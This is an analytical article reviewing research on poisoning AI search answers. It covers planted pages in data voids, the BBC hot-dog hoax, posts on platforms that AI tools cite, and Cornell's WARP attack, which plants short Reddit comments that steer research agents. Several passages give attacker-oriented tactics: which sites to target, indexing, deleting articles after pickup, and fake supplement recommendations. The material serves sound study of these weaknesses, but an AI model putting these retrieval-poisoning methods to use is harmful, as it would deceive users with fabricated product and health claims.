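Only the ratios for breaking news and loaded questions differ significantly from 1, and the breaking news estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 8.2. The researchers suggest that news pages benefit from being recent and mentioning a real event, and that loaded questions may make the models more cautious, but they didn't test either explanation.

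The breaking-news experiment shows that a false detail about a real event can last in AI answers if nobody contradicts it. The events were trade fairs, conferences and funding announcements, and the false details were too trivial for any reporter to check. The pages had also been online for 25 days by the time the team collected its answers, so the result doesn't show that an attacker can outcompete news coverage in the first hours after a disaster.

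Ulvexa is a new term, and its seller would probably start with a cheap site. Four of the 56 topics were new terms on submitted free sites, and their pages appeared in 12 of 36 answers. The topic most similar to Ulvexa was "Microbiome Boost Therapy", an invented treatment for gut health, whose page appeared in five of nine answers. Four topics are too few for a reliable rate, but there is no sign in these results that pages about a made-up health product are harder to get into answers than pages about the other new terms.

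### Page style

Guides to generative engine optimization recommend many ways to write a page so that AI tools will cite it. Guerra's team collected 15 such features from earlier work and first checked which ones correlate with ChatGPT retrieving or citing a page on an ordinary topic. For 282 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, they compared the pages that ChatGPT retrieved or cited with those it passed over.

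The odds of retrieval were 2.26 times as high for pages with accurate technical terms and 2.11 times as high for pages with statistics near the top. They were slightly higher for pages that referred to other sources. Pages with a summary at the top were just as likely to be retrieved as other pages but were cited more, possibly because models read only the beginning of some pages. Pages with smooth, polished prose had lower odds of both retrieval and citation. These are correlations among existing pages, so they don't prove that adding statistics to a page will get it cited.

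For the main experiment, the team chose five features: technical terms, statistics, references, an early summary and a passage of safety advice. They put all five on 46 pages and none on the other 10. The features made no detectable difference. Pages with them did slightly worse than pages without them (odds ratio 0.91).

Writing style may matter less on a topic that nobody else has covered, because there is so little competition. On a busy topic, a page with good statistics may displace one without them. When only one page covers the subject, the model can only use it or leave it out. An inexperienced attacker could therefore focus on getting the page indexed, without needing any skill in writing for machines.

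### What users can do about it

Neither the AI tool nor the tone of the question made a statistically significant difference to how often the page appeared. It appeared in 33% of Gemini's answers and 30% of answers from each of the other two tools. It appeared in 34% of answers to excited questions, 31% for neutral ones and 28% for skeptical ones. The odds ratios were 1.30 for excitement and 0.77 for skepticism. Both are in the expected direction, but differences that small could be due to chance in a sample of 56 topics.

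Because a non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no effect, the researchers also ran equivalence tests, which estimate how large an effect the data can exclude. For AI tool and tone, they could exclude effects that double or halve the odds of success relative to the average. Starting from a success rate of 31%, doubling the odds gives 47% and halving them gives 18%, so a skeptical tone might lower the rate to 22% without this experiment detecting it. For page style, they could exclude effects that change the odds by a factor of 1.5, which corresponds to a range of 23% to 40%.

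The finding that the choice of AI tool made little difference may hold across the whole mix of sites but not for the free sites that a small attacker would use. On those sites, a Gemini user saw the planted page a third as often as a ChatGPT user, though the team didn't test this gap separately. The regression assumes that hosting affects all three tools in the same way, and the figures for Gemini and ChatGPT suggest otherwise.

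When the researchers made each neutral question more detailed by adding two phrases from the planted page, the page appeared in 39% of answers instead of 31%. An attacker who teaches people more of the page's vocabulary may get better results. Asking the AI to look for newer discussions raised the figure from 31% to 34%, with no increase for ChatGPT. The researchers advise keeping questions short and skeptical.

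Skepticism in the question had a clearer effect on warnings. Of the 149 answers that cited or used the planted content, 109 (73%) contained no warning about it. Any expression of doubt near the claim counted as a warning, such as a remark that the source wasn't official. Among these answers, warnings appeared in 41% of those to skeptical questions, 25% of those to excited ones and 16% of those to neutral ones. ChatGPT was the most responsive, with a warning in 7 of 13 answers to skeptical questions. Gemini gave a warning in 1 of 18 answers to neutral questions.

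A parent who asks what Ulvexa is without showing any doubt is therefore the least likely to get a warning. For a submitted free site, 54 of 189 answers included the planted content itself, not just a link. If 73% of those lacked a warning, roughly one answer in five repeated the attacker's claims without any sign of doubt. The models date from the turn of 2026, and current ones may be more careful.

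### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, showed the same weakness with much less preparation. Germain had heard from a search specialist that a single blog post could change AI tools' answers. Germain then published an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal website. The article ranked Germain first, ahead of several real colleagues who had agreed to take part and some invented ones. It based the ranking on the "2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International", a made-up event where Germain had supposedly eaten seven and a half hot dogs.

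Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Gemini copied the text almost word for word, both in its app and in Google's AI Overviews, while Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat it. Germain then did it again with a list of fictional traffic police officers who were good at hula-hooping.

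The question of which technology journalists eat the most hot dogs was a data void. No other page answered it, and Gizmodo checked Google's figures and found no sign of search interest in the topic.

The site differed from the cheapest ones in Guerra's experiment. It had little traffic, but it was already online and belonged to a working journalist, and Google picked up the new article within a day. In those respects it was more like the team's old domain than a new site with no history. Neither account gives the site's age. The demonstration shows that someone with an existing website can fill a void within a day, but it is weaker evidence that someone with a newly registered domain could do the same.

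A new page has to compete once other pages cover the same topic. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title from Germain by publishing an article about a later contest, in Paris, in which she ranked herself first. The AI tool still named Germain. Germain attributes this to the several pages that mentioned the original claim by then, including the BBC story, which said it was false.

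The answers changed after the BBC published the story. When Gizmodo asked the question, Google's AI Overview said no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT listed hypothetical champions. When pressed for real information, it named Germain and said the claim came from a single misleading or humorous source.

The publicity alone could explain the change, even if the companies fixed nothing. Within days, news articles explained that the claim was a hoax, so the topic now had other coverage and any system that searched for it would find the correction. The hula-hoop list supports this explanation. During the Scientific American interview, after the BBC story, the host searched for the best hula-hooping traffic police, and Google's AI Overview presented two of the invented officers as real. A fix for the general weakness should have prevented this too.

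On May 15, 2026, Google added a line to its written rules stating that its spam policies also apply to AI answers in Google Search, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that Google describes this as a clarification of rules it already enforced. If so, the rules already covered Germain's page when Google's AI was repeating it.

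### Topics that others have covered

Golebiewski and boyd argue that deleting bad pages won't close a void, because new pages can replace them, and that someone has to publish good material instead. The hot-dog case supports this. But it would be hard to prepare good material on every word that a fraudster might invent, and nobody would have written a page on Ulvexa before its seller did.

The same reasoning suggests that a new website should do much worse on a subject that already has good coverage, but neither Germain nor Guerra's team tested this. The researchers point out that a fair comparison would be difficult, because success varies so much between voids that any difference might be due to the topic rather than the amount of existing coverage. The test would also mean publishing false claims about subjects such as vaccines that real people could come across.

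The experiment included one small test on a heavily reported topic, the Epstein case. The team made up a nonsensical claim linking the case to an acrylic-nail company and published it on a free site. It appeared in one of nine answers, compared with 29% for free sites in general. One topic is too few to establish a rate, and even here the question asked about a detail that no other page mentioned.

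## Posts on public platforms that AI search already cites

An attacker with a new website has to get it indexed, and it may still not rank. A post on a large public site has an advantage because crawlers already visit the site and AI tools already cite it.

Liu and colleagues, mostly at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested this route in March and April 2026. The attacker asks an AI tool ordinary questions, notes which sites it cites, publishes an article on one of those sites and keeps asking until the article appears in an answer.

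This route exists because Medium, a blogging site, decides what may appear on Medium, while OpenAI decides what ChatGPT may cite. Medium's moderators check articles against Medium's rules, which a bland article about a nonexistent keyboard may not break. OpenAI has more reason to care whether the keyboard exists, but it doesn't control who publishes on Medium. The researchers call this mismatch the "citation-governance gap".

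### Which sites AI tools cite

To find out which sites matter, the team put 120 questions to ten AI tools in March 2026. ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity and Grok mainly serve the English-language web. The other six are Chinese: Baidu's Wenxin, ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. The questions were split equally among product comparisons, technical details, news and opinions, and about half were in Chinese. One question was which of two brands of leggings holds up better after 50 washes.

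The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. The 20 domains that each tool cited most accounted for between 20.5% (DeepSeek) and 70.8% (Wenxin) of its citations. Baidu's self-publishing platform, Baijiahao, alone received 20% of Wenxin's citations. ChatGPT's most-cited domain was Wikipedia, with only 3.2%, and Perplexity's was YouTube, with 3.7%.

The English-language tools spread their citations more widely than Wenxin does. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a separate audit, found that the top 25 domains received 30% of ChatGPT's citations, 28% of Gemini's, 32% of Perplexity's and 16% of Microsoft Copilot's. More than 80% of the domains ChatGPT cited appeared only once or twice. A short list of sites is worth targeting for these tools, but most of their citations go to other domains.

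According to *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Gemini and Google's AI Overviews are significantly less likely than ordinary Google Search to retrieve pages from popular websites.

Someone selling a product has fewer sites to target than someone spreading a false news story. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, the top 20 domains received 47% of the typical tool's citations on product questions and 31% on news.

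An attacker also needs a different list of sites for each tool. On average, two tools shared only six or seven of their top 20 domains, although Google's AI search and Grok shared eight of their top ten. The Chinese tools rarely cited the main English-language sites, apart from technical ones such as GitHub. Reddit received 572 citations from only four tools, while SMZDM, a Chinese shopping advice site, received 268 from all ten. These totals overrepresent Grok, which gave 52 citations per question and produced more than a third of all citations collected.

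Whether public posts are worth an attacker's effort can depend on the AI search engine. In the commercial questions that Chen and Koudas studied, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the companies' own websites, while 83% of Gemini's went to third-party sites, including 13% to Reddit. A fake review on a public site therefore has more chances to appear in Gemini's answers than in ChatGPT's, at least when people ask about established companies.

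### Who can post there

Of the ten domains each AI search tool cited most, between six and ten let ordinary people publish, with an average of 8.2. Ordinary users didn't necessarily write the cited pages, though. YouTube, for example, also carries videos from broadcasters and universities.

Liu and colleagues then tried to post on 22 sites, chosen because AI tools cited them heavily or widely. On 15 of them, opening an account and posting were both easy or moderately difficult. Medium, GitHub and LinkedIn asked for an email address, and most Chinese sites asked for a phone number. Some sites capped daily posts, at two on the programmers' site CSDN and 15 on Baijiahao. A few, including SMZDM and Instagram, might automatically flag accounts or "shadowban" them, which hides their posts without telling the user.

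Other sites were harder to post on. Sohu and NetEase, two Chinese news portals, checked users' real names and IDs, which would deter fraudsters more than marketers. Yahoo published only content from its media partners. The test didn't include Wikipedia, where an attacker would edit an existing article instead of posting a new one.

The two halves of the process don't always belong to different companies. Baidu owns both Wenxin and Baijiahao, and *GEOHunter* (2026), a study of a Chinese promotion network, notes that Qihoo 360 similarly runs both an AI search engine and a publishing platform, 360kuai. The Chinese tools in the survey by Liu and colleagues cited their owners' sites heavily:

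| AI tool | Owner | Share of citations to the owner's sites | Compared with other tools' citations of the same sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 25.9% | 13.5 times as high |
| Wenxin | Baidu | 24.4% | 13.7 times as high |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 14.2% | 6.3 times as high |

The figures don't show whether the companies favor their own sites deliberately or index them better. A company that owns both the AI search service and the platform could compare an account's history with the citations its posts receive, which OpenAI can't do for Medium. Baijiahao was still easy to use despite this common ownership, since joining took a phone number and posts went up within minutes.

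### Reddit

Reddit is probably the most attractive target for an attacker who writes in English. It was the most cited site on two of the four English-language tools, and both OpenAI and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have deals to use its content, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026).

Joining Reddit is easy, but a new account is of little use. Many of the site's thousands of communities require a minimum karma score to post, often between 10 and 100 points, according to Search Engine Journal. Users can earn karma by writing comments that others like, so meeting the requirement mostly takes time. Volunteer moderators in each community can also delete posts. Liu and colleagues rated the risk of deletion as high on only two of the sites they tested, Reddit and NetEase.

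In March 2026 the company announced labels for permitted bots and human verification for some accounts (PPC Land, 2026). It also checks for signs of abuse when someone creates an account, and its systems flag about 25,000 suspicious posts a day, according to TechCentral.ie.

These barriers stop some marketers but not all. Shanzila Ahmed of the agency ReachLLM told TechCentral.ie that ChatGPT quickly quotes some of the agency's posts, but Reddit removes others immediately. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that peptide sellers spammed a community of "biohackers" to influence AI search.

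Reddit's rules also affected which sites Liu and colleagues tested. For each AI tool, they chose the most cited site on which they could publish, and Reddit was never the one chosen. Their results therefore don't show how well a new Reddit thread would do.

### Three topics on nine sites

The team published three articles, one per topic, on each of nine sites: Baijiahao, WeChat Official Accounts, CSDN, SMZDM, Zhihu, Sohu, Douyin, YouTube and Medium. ChatGPT drafted the articles and the researchers edited them. All followed one template with subheadings, a question-and-answer section and some statistics or quotations, so the experiment can't show whether the format helped.

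The first topic was an invented concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which supposedly reduces bubbles in spacecraft fuel tanks. The second was a real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, to which the researchers added statistics from an analytics firm that doesn't exist. The third was an invented keyboard that splits into two halves. Before publishing, the researchers confirmed that none of the ten AI tools had any information about the concept or the keyboard, and that the made-up statistics didn't appear in any of the tools' answers.

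They then asked every tool five questions on each topic, every day for a week. The questions started general and moved toward a decision. The last question about the keyboard, for instance, was whether to buy it.

| | Invented concept | Opinion | Invented keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools that cited an article | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Answers with a link, whole week (estimate) | 129 of about 350 (37%) | 16 of about 350 (5%) | 31 of about 350 (9%) |
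| Answers with a link, after a tool's first citation | 129 of 205 (63%) | 16 of 85 (19%) | 31 of 85 (36%) |
| Answers with a marker, after a tool's first citation | 66 of 205 (32%) | 3 of 85 (4%) | 4 of 85 (5%) |

The weak result for the opinion topic could be due to existing pages crowding out new ones. But each column covers only one topic, and the topics differ in more than the amount of competition. The researchers say they can't isolate a single cause. The keyboard did much worse than the concept even though it had no more prior coverage, possibly because a question about buying a keyboard also brings up pages about real keyboards.

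Some answers linked to an article without repeating any of its distinctive content. Qwen cited the keyboard articles in 20 of its 35 answers, but only one answer contained a marker. Such links are of little use to an attacker who wants the answer itself to praise a product, unless the user clicks on them.

### Why the citation rate is both 17.5% and 62.9%

The paper's overall citation rate of 17.5% and its 62.9% rate both come from this experiment. The 129 answers used to calculate the 62.9% rate are also included in the overall rate.

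The 17.5% rate is 176 of the 1,004 answers across all three topics. The 62.9% rate covers only answers about the concept, counted from each tool's first citation onward. ChatGPT appears to have first cited an article on the fourth day, so its answers from the first three days count toward the 17.5% rate but not the 62.9% rate. DeepSeek and Qwen never cited the concept, so the 62.9% rate excludes them.

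The higher rate estimates only how often a tool cites an article once it has started to do so. It slightly overstates this, because the day of the first citation always includes at least one success. Yuanbao's rate of 100% is based on five answers from what seems to have been the last day of the week.

The paper doesn't give a success rate for invented concepts that includes the failures. An attacker would want that rate before deciding whether to invent one. Five questions to ten tools over seven days should produce 350 answers, which puts the rate at about 37%. The true figures are slightly higher than the estimates in the table because the team collected 1,004 answers in total, not the full 1,050.

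The average hides large differences in how the tools treated the invented concept, as the table below shows. The first column is inferred from the paper's count of answers for each tool.

| AI tool | First cited on day | Answers with a link from then on | Answers with a marker from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 1 | 30 of 32 | 17 |
| Doubao | 1 | 30 of 35 | 23 |
| Google's AI search | 1 | 15 of 33 | 2 |
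| Perplexity | 1 | 13 of 35 | 0 |
| Wenxin | 3 | 16 of 25 | 12 |
| Kimi | 4 | 13 of 20 | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 4 | 7 of 20 | 2 |
| Yuanbao | 7 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| Qwen, DeepSeek | never | – | – |

Of the tools tested, most people who read English use ChatGPT, Google's AI search or Perplexity. Over the week, these three gave about 100 answers on the concept. A link appeared in 35 of them and a marker in only about four. The experiment may understate what is possible on these tools, since seven of the nine sites were Chinese. Still, the 62.9% figure considerably overstates the risk to a ChatGPT user.

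### Ten more topics

One concept is too few to estimate a success rate, so the team repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including a snack shop, a theme park, a television show and a toy. For each topic they published three articles, on Sohu, YouTube and CSDN, and asked all ten AI tools three questions a day for a week.

At least one tool picked up nine of the ten topics. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% linked to an article and 28.8% contained a marker. That is close to the estimated 37% for the first concept, with a third as many articles. But the three sites had done best in the earlier test, so an attacker who doesn't know which sites work should expect lower rates.

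For a given topic, each tool tended to cite the articles either most of the time or not at all that week. Of the 100 combinations of ten topics and ten tools, 49 produced at least one citation, and about two-thirds of the answers in those 49 had a link. DeepSeek again cited nothing. An attacker who checks the answers for a few days could therefore see which tools had cited the articles and try other sites for the rest.

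Markers appeared almost as often as links in this test, whereas in the first one they appeared less than half as often as links. The team doesn't explain the difference, but it may be because an answer about a shop naturally repeats its prices and opening hours, which were the markers for some of these topics.

Invented products did worse than invented places and ideas, as the keyboard had. The rate was 22% for a smart-home device, 23% for the toy and zero for a scented storage box, compared with 40% for the other seven topics together. The researchers think the storage box failed because the AI tools misread its name. The rate for someone selling a fake product would probably be nearer 20% than 40%, and a name that can't be mistaken for ordinary words would probably work better.

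Liu and colleagues say they don't claim to reliably control arbitrary answers, rankings or recommendations. Nearly all the topics they tested had little or no competition, and they avoided health, finance and politics for ethical reasons. If AI tools are more careful with medical questions, these experiments would not have shown it. They expect the exact rates to change as the companies update their products, but think the concentration of citations and the low barriers will last longer.

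### Does the choice of site matter?

To test whether the choice of site matters, the team wrote pairs of articles about five obscure travel destinations. They posted one article from each pair on a site that AI tools often cited in the March survey and the other on a site that the tools rarely or never cited. The two articles matched in structure, length and timing but gave conflicting details, so the researchers could tell which one an answer had used.

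The article on the preferred site appeared first in all five pairs. If the site made no difference, this would happen about one time in 32. The team then kept adding articles to the less cited sites, trying to get one to appear. The site that needed the fewest took 20 articles. On a WordPress site that the team hosted itself, 40 articles received no citation within a week.

The articles' content may also explain the result. The researchers say they varied which article took which side, but in the paper's summary of the topics, the article on the preferred site is always the favorable one. For example, one describes sulfur springs and camping beside a magma lake, while its rival warns of toxic gas and the lack of toilets. A travel question may match a favorable guide better. The experiment supports choosing a site that AI tools already cite, but it can't show that one article there has the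 same effect as 20 elsewhere, and the researchers warn against using that ratio as a conversion rate.

### The 40 WordPress articles

The WordPress site failed, but in the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, pages on free new sites appeared in 29% of answers after the team submitted them to Google. The two results are compatible because the tests differed in at least three ways.

Indexing is probably the most important factor. Guerra and colleagues left some pages for search engines to discover, and all of them failed. If nobody submitted the WordPress site to Google, it was in the same position, and writing more articles wouldn't have changed that.

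Waiting time matters too. The WordPress test ended after a week, while Guerra and colleagues waited 25 days.

The topics also differed. Guerra and colleagues asked about claims that appeared on no other page, whereas the WordPress articles were about a real place and so competed with any other pages about it, including the team's own article on a preferred site.

Nobody has yet submitted such a site to Google, waited a month and compared it with a public platform on the same topic. On the evidence so far, the main advantage of a public platform seems to be speed. The seller of Ulvexa has no competition and can wait a few weeks, so a website may work nearly as well, and no moderator can delete it. An attacker who needs results within days has much more reason to use a site that AI tools already cite.

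### More articles

Posting more on the same site brings more citations, but each additional post adds fewer. The team made up six parts of a military exoskeleton, such as a helmet and a cooling suit, and published a different number of articles about each on Sohu.

| Articles on Sohu | Citations | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 61 | 31 |
| 5 | 65 | 13 |
| 10 | 80 | 8 |
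| 15 | 98 | 7 |
| 20 | 128 | 6 |

Twenty times as many articles came with about five times as many citations. But each row covers a different invention, published at a different time, and citation rates varied considerably between inventions in the ten-topic test. The jump from one article to two may have occurred only because the helmet was an easier topic than the backpack. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the increase as an association, not an effect of the extra articles.

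The totals also count links rather than answers. Putting five questions to ten tools produces 50 answers, so if the team asked each question once, many answers must have linked to several of the articles to reach 128 citations. Publishing more articles might therefore make an answer look better supported without reaching more people.

Publishing more articles increased citations on only some tools. Grok's citations rose at each step, but Wenxin's and Doubao's peaked at 15 articles. ChatGPT and Qwen never cited any of the articles. Google's AI search cited only the inventions with the fewest articles. This is consistent with a spam filter catching large batches of similar pages, but the team didn't test for that. On this evidence, an attacker with 20 articles would do better to spread them over several sites than to put them all on one.

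### Delay and deletion

AI search tools can cite a public post quickly. Some tools cited the invented concept within a day, while others took more than five days. In the team's one purchase from a promotion service, Doubao cited a new post within an hour of delivery. The delay depended on the topic as well as the tool. Qwen never cited the invented concept, but it cited both the opinion and the keyboard articles on the first day.

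Citations can also build up over time. On the tenth day, Doubao's answers to five questions about the concept contained 34 links to the team's articles, an average of almost seven per answer.

After asking the eleventh day's questions, the researchers deleted all 27 articles and kept asking for four more days. The tools had stopped citing the opinion articles by the next day. Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the concept when the test ended, and several other tools occasionally cited them too. The citations of the keyboard articles came from Qwen before the deletion and from Yuanbao and Doubao afterward.

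The tools or their search providers probably update their stored copies of pages on different schedules. The daily questions stopped after four days, so the experiment doesn't show how long deleted articles can last.

The delay could help an attacker, who can delete an article once AI tools have picked it up. A user who then clicks the citation may find only an error page, with no account name, date or sales pitch to make them suspicious.

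## Comments and edits on pages that already rank

An attacker who comments on a popular Reddit thread can avoid the work of getting a new website or article into search results, because the thread already appears there. The comment can also reach people who have never heard of the product. A website about Ulvexa helps its seller only when parents search for that name, but a comment in a thread about children's supplements could put the name in front of anyone who asks an AI tool about the subject.

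Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech first described this attack in May 2026 and call it WARP, for Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning. The attacker searches for a topic in many different wordings, notes which editable pages keep appearing in the results, and adds a short passage to one of them.

### Recurrence

An attacker can't predict an agent's exact searches, but may not need to. There are only so many useful pages about how to cancel an Xfinity internet contract, and differently worded searches often lead to the same ones. The team measures this with a page's recurrence, the share of questions on a topic for which the agent retrieves that page:

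ρ(u) = (number of questions in Q for which the agent retrieves u) ÷ (number of questions in Q)

Here u is the page and Q is the set of questions. If an agent retrieves a thread for 8 of 11 questions about dating apps, the thread's recurrence is 8/11, or 0.73. A thread retrieved for only one of the 11 has a recurrence of 0.09 and is a poor target. Recurrence measures only how often the agent retrieves the page. The agent may still cut the text short or ignore it.

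The main experiment used 176 questions on 11 topics, such as brunch in Detroit, antivirus software and canceling Amazon Prime. Each topic began with one to three questions, and GPT-5.1 reworded each one ten times. The questions within a topic were therefore very similar, which makes recurrence more likely. The team also chose topics where people tend to rely on forum advice, so the results don't represent AI search in general.

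The team ran the questions through three open-source research agents: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing a Roomba with a Dyson vacuum cleaner.

Some topics had many more targets than others. STORM retrieved 48 UGC pages that each came up for at least two questions about canceling Xfinity. It found only one such page for weight-loss supplements, and the other two agents found none, probably because health authorities and similar sites dominate those results.

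The best pages to target also depend on the agent, even though all three agents used Google results. STORM and Co-STORM had 181 recurring UGC pages between them but shared only 37. A comment on a shared page could affect both agents, but an attacker who checked only one agent could easily choose a page that the other rarely reads.

### Thirteen added words

For the attack, GPT-4o-mini wrote a passage promoting an invented product or service for each topic, then shortened it to about 13 words. The team's software added this text to the search snippets before the agent received them. The team tried three kinds of target: the UGC page that came up most often for the topic, the top three such pages, and every page in the subreddit or forum section that came up most often.

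| Agent | Target | Exposure | Citation | Mention | Mention when exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One page | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| Co-STORM | Three pages | 66.1% | 66.1% | 40.9% | 61.9% |
| Co-STORM | Whole subreddit | 66.7% | 66.7% | 40.7% | 61.0% |
| STORM | One page | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| STORM | Three pages | 87.5% | 64.6% | 45.8% | 52.4% |
| STORM | Whole subreddit | 90.3% | 72.9% | 51.4% | 56.9% |
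| OmniThink | One page | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| OmniThink | Three pages | 78.7% | 52.5% | 32.8% | 41.7% |
| OmniThink | Whole subreddit | 86.4% | 39.9% | 20.0% | 23.1% |

In one example, a 12-word sentence about Sol Azteca, an invented restaurant in Austin, led Co-STORM to call the restaurant "highly recommended". Co-STORM listed it beside real restaurants and linked to the Reddit thread.

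Reports named the product only when the agent had received the planted text, so the mention rate is the exposure rate multiplied by the mention rate among exposed runs. For one page on Co-STORM, this is 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307. For STORM, it is 0.762 × 0.486 = 0.370, which differs from the published 37.1% because of rounding.

The same figures show where the attack fails. Out of 100 Co-STORM runs, about 39 never received the text, and another 30 received it but left the product out of the report. For OmniThink, the numbers were 43 and 36. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is getting the text to the agent, which was the larger obstacle for Co-STORM and OmniThink. STORM, which searches more widely, missed the text in only 24 runs but left the product out in another 39.

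Targeting three pages instead of one raised the mention rate by 9 to 11 percentage points. Covering a whole subreddit added little more, except on STORM. It would also require posting in many threads, which moderators are more likely to notice. On OmniThink, covering the whole subreddit reduced the mention rate to 20%, although exposure rose. OmniThink passes on only the three passages most similar to each section of its report, so it may have dropped text from less relevant threads.

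According to the paper's abstract, agents cited the attacker's content in 38% to 51% of reports. That range matches the last column of the table, which excludes runs in which the agent never received the text. Across all runs with one target page, the mention rate was 22% to 37%. Triedman gave Indicator a range of 20% to 40%, which is closer to what an attacker would see.

Even the 37% may be a little high, because it may leave out the two supplement topics, on which STORM never received the planted text. The published percentages don't fit 176 runs, but STORM's results for one page fit 53 mentions in 143 runs, which is the number of questions left without those topics. Counting the questions on those topics as failures would lower STORM's rate to 30%.

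### Longer text and full threads

The team repeated the attack on the Xfinity topic with passages of different lengths to see how much text it needs. The table shows how often the report named the invented service in runs where the agent had received the text.

| Words added | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15% | 43% | 25% |
| 13 | 72% | 67% | 50% |
| 18 | 79% | 80% | 38% |
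| 21 | 100% | 89% | 50% |
| 26 | 100% | 64% | 50% |
| 35 | 95% | 91% | 38% |
| 131 | 100% | 76% | 50% |

The agents usually cited even the eight-word version, but the researchers think it gave the model too little to base a recommendation on. One ordinary sentence of about 20 words did nearly as well as a long paragraph. Length made no clear difference on OmniThink, where the main obstacle was getting the passage selected.

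Small differences in this table mean little. About 13 words on the same topic produced mention rates of 41% for Co-STORM and 44% for STORM in the main experiment, but 72% and 67% here. The wording may have differed, and each figure comes from a small number of runs.

Triedman suggests in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that 11 to 15 words are enough because a snippet that closely resembles the question can be especially convincing to a language model. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it by varying the resemblance. The prompt for the longer passages did include 80% of each topic's questions, so the text was somewhat tailored to them before it was shortened.

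When the agents read full Reddit threads instead of snippets, the attack lost more of its effect across all runs than in exposed runs alone. With three target pages, the mention rate across all runs fell from 41% to 19% on Co-STORM, from 46% to 31% on STORM and from 33% to 18% on OmniThink. Much of the decline on Co-STORM came from lower exposure, which fell from 66% with snippets to 36% with full threads. Co-STORM keeps only 1,000 words per turn of its conversation, so the planted text, which came at the end of each thread, may often have been cut off.

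### Topics

The topic made at least as much difference as the agent. These are again the mention rates when the agent received the text, with one target page and about 13 words. A dash means the agent never received the text.

| Topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives to AAA roadside assistance | 67% | 100% | 45% |
| Brunch in Detroit | 89% | 70% | 30% |
| Dating apps for divorced men over 50 | 73% | 82% | 40% |
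| Mexican food near Austin | 63% | 27% | 50% |
| Antivirus software | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Canceling Xfinity | 41% | 44% | 62% |
| Canceling Amazon Prime | 29% | 40% | 50% |
| Cryptocurrency to buy | 30% | 0% | 22% |
| Roomba or Dyson | 14% | 18% | – |
| Supplements for muscle | – | – | 0% |
| Supplements for weight loss | – | – | – |

Zhang and colleagues suspect that an unknown roadside service fits naturally into a discussion of alternatives to AAA, while the model is more likely to reject an unknown cryptocurrency. Most topics had only 11 questions, so a rate of 14% may be one report out of seven. Still, the low rates for vacuum cleaners make sense, because someone choosing between a Roomba and a Dyson hasn't asked for a third option.

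The vacuum topic also shows that a system won't always receive text planted on a page it has retrieved repeatedly. OmniThink had retrieved the same video for all 11 questions when nothing was altered, but none of its attack runs on that topic received the planted text. The paper doesn't explain why, but search results may have changed between the two sets of runs.

### The supplement questions

The attack failed on both general supplement topics, but people also ask about specific compounds, on which health authorities may have published little. The team tested questions about such compounds separately after moderators of supplement forums reported spam aimed at AI tools.

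The researchers collected post titles from people deciding whether to take something, on subreddits such as r/Supplements and r/Peptides. They kept only those about a hand-picked list of compounds with thin evidence, mainly experimental peptides and drugs that people take in the hope of living longer. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the posts as 460 questions for Co-STORM. The planted snippet described someone who was disappointed with the compound in the question and did better on a made-up one.

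The attack failed mostly because Co-STORM never received the planted text, which happened in 361 of the 414 failed runs. In the 99 runs where it did receive the text, 46 reports (46%) named the invented compound, close to the 51% rate on the other topics. Once it had the planted text, Co-STORM was therefore almost as likely to name something people might inject as it was to name the products and services in the main experiment.

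In one report, Co-STORM mixed the planted comment with real data. It gave a drug-review site's figure that 19% of users hadn't found a medicine effective, then added that some of them had switched to the invented compound. Readers would have had no reason to suspect that the claim about switching came from a single comment.

The 10% success rate may overstate or understate what an attacker could achieve. The questions began as Reddit posts, so a search may find Reddit threads more easily for them than for questions that people type into an AI tool. But the questions covered dozens of compounds, and an attacker who concentrated on one might find a page that comes up far more often.

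### From the simulation to a live page

On a live site, moderators may delete the comment, or the search snippet may leave it out. The Cornell team's simulation doesn't show how often either happens.

Suppose half of all planted comments survive and a quarter of the survivors appear in the snippet. Co-STORM's mention rate for one page would then fall from 30.7% to 3.8%. Both shares are guesses, but losses like these are why the simulated rate isn't a forecast. An attacker could also exceed the simulated rate by posting in several threads or getting a comment near the top.

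Old forum comments have reached live AI answers without anyone planning it. In 2024 Google's AI Overviews recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI tool reported that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. It had combined a Reddit hoax with a fake local news site and a real report of a rabies death in Ohio, according to Onyx Digital's *The correction runs on a different clock* (2026).

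There is less evidence on how often deliberate attempts succeed. A moderator of the biohackers subreddit told 404 Media about a thread in which someone asked for advice on their cholesterol and showed screenshots from an app. After other users replied, the author edited the post to add a link to the app. The moderator, who believes the app's makers wrote the thread, eventually deleted it. It's unclear from the account whether any AI tool picked it up.
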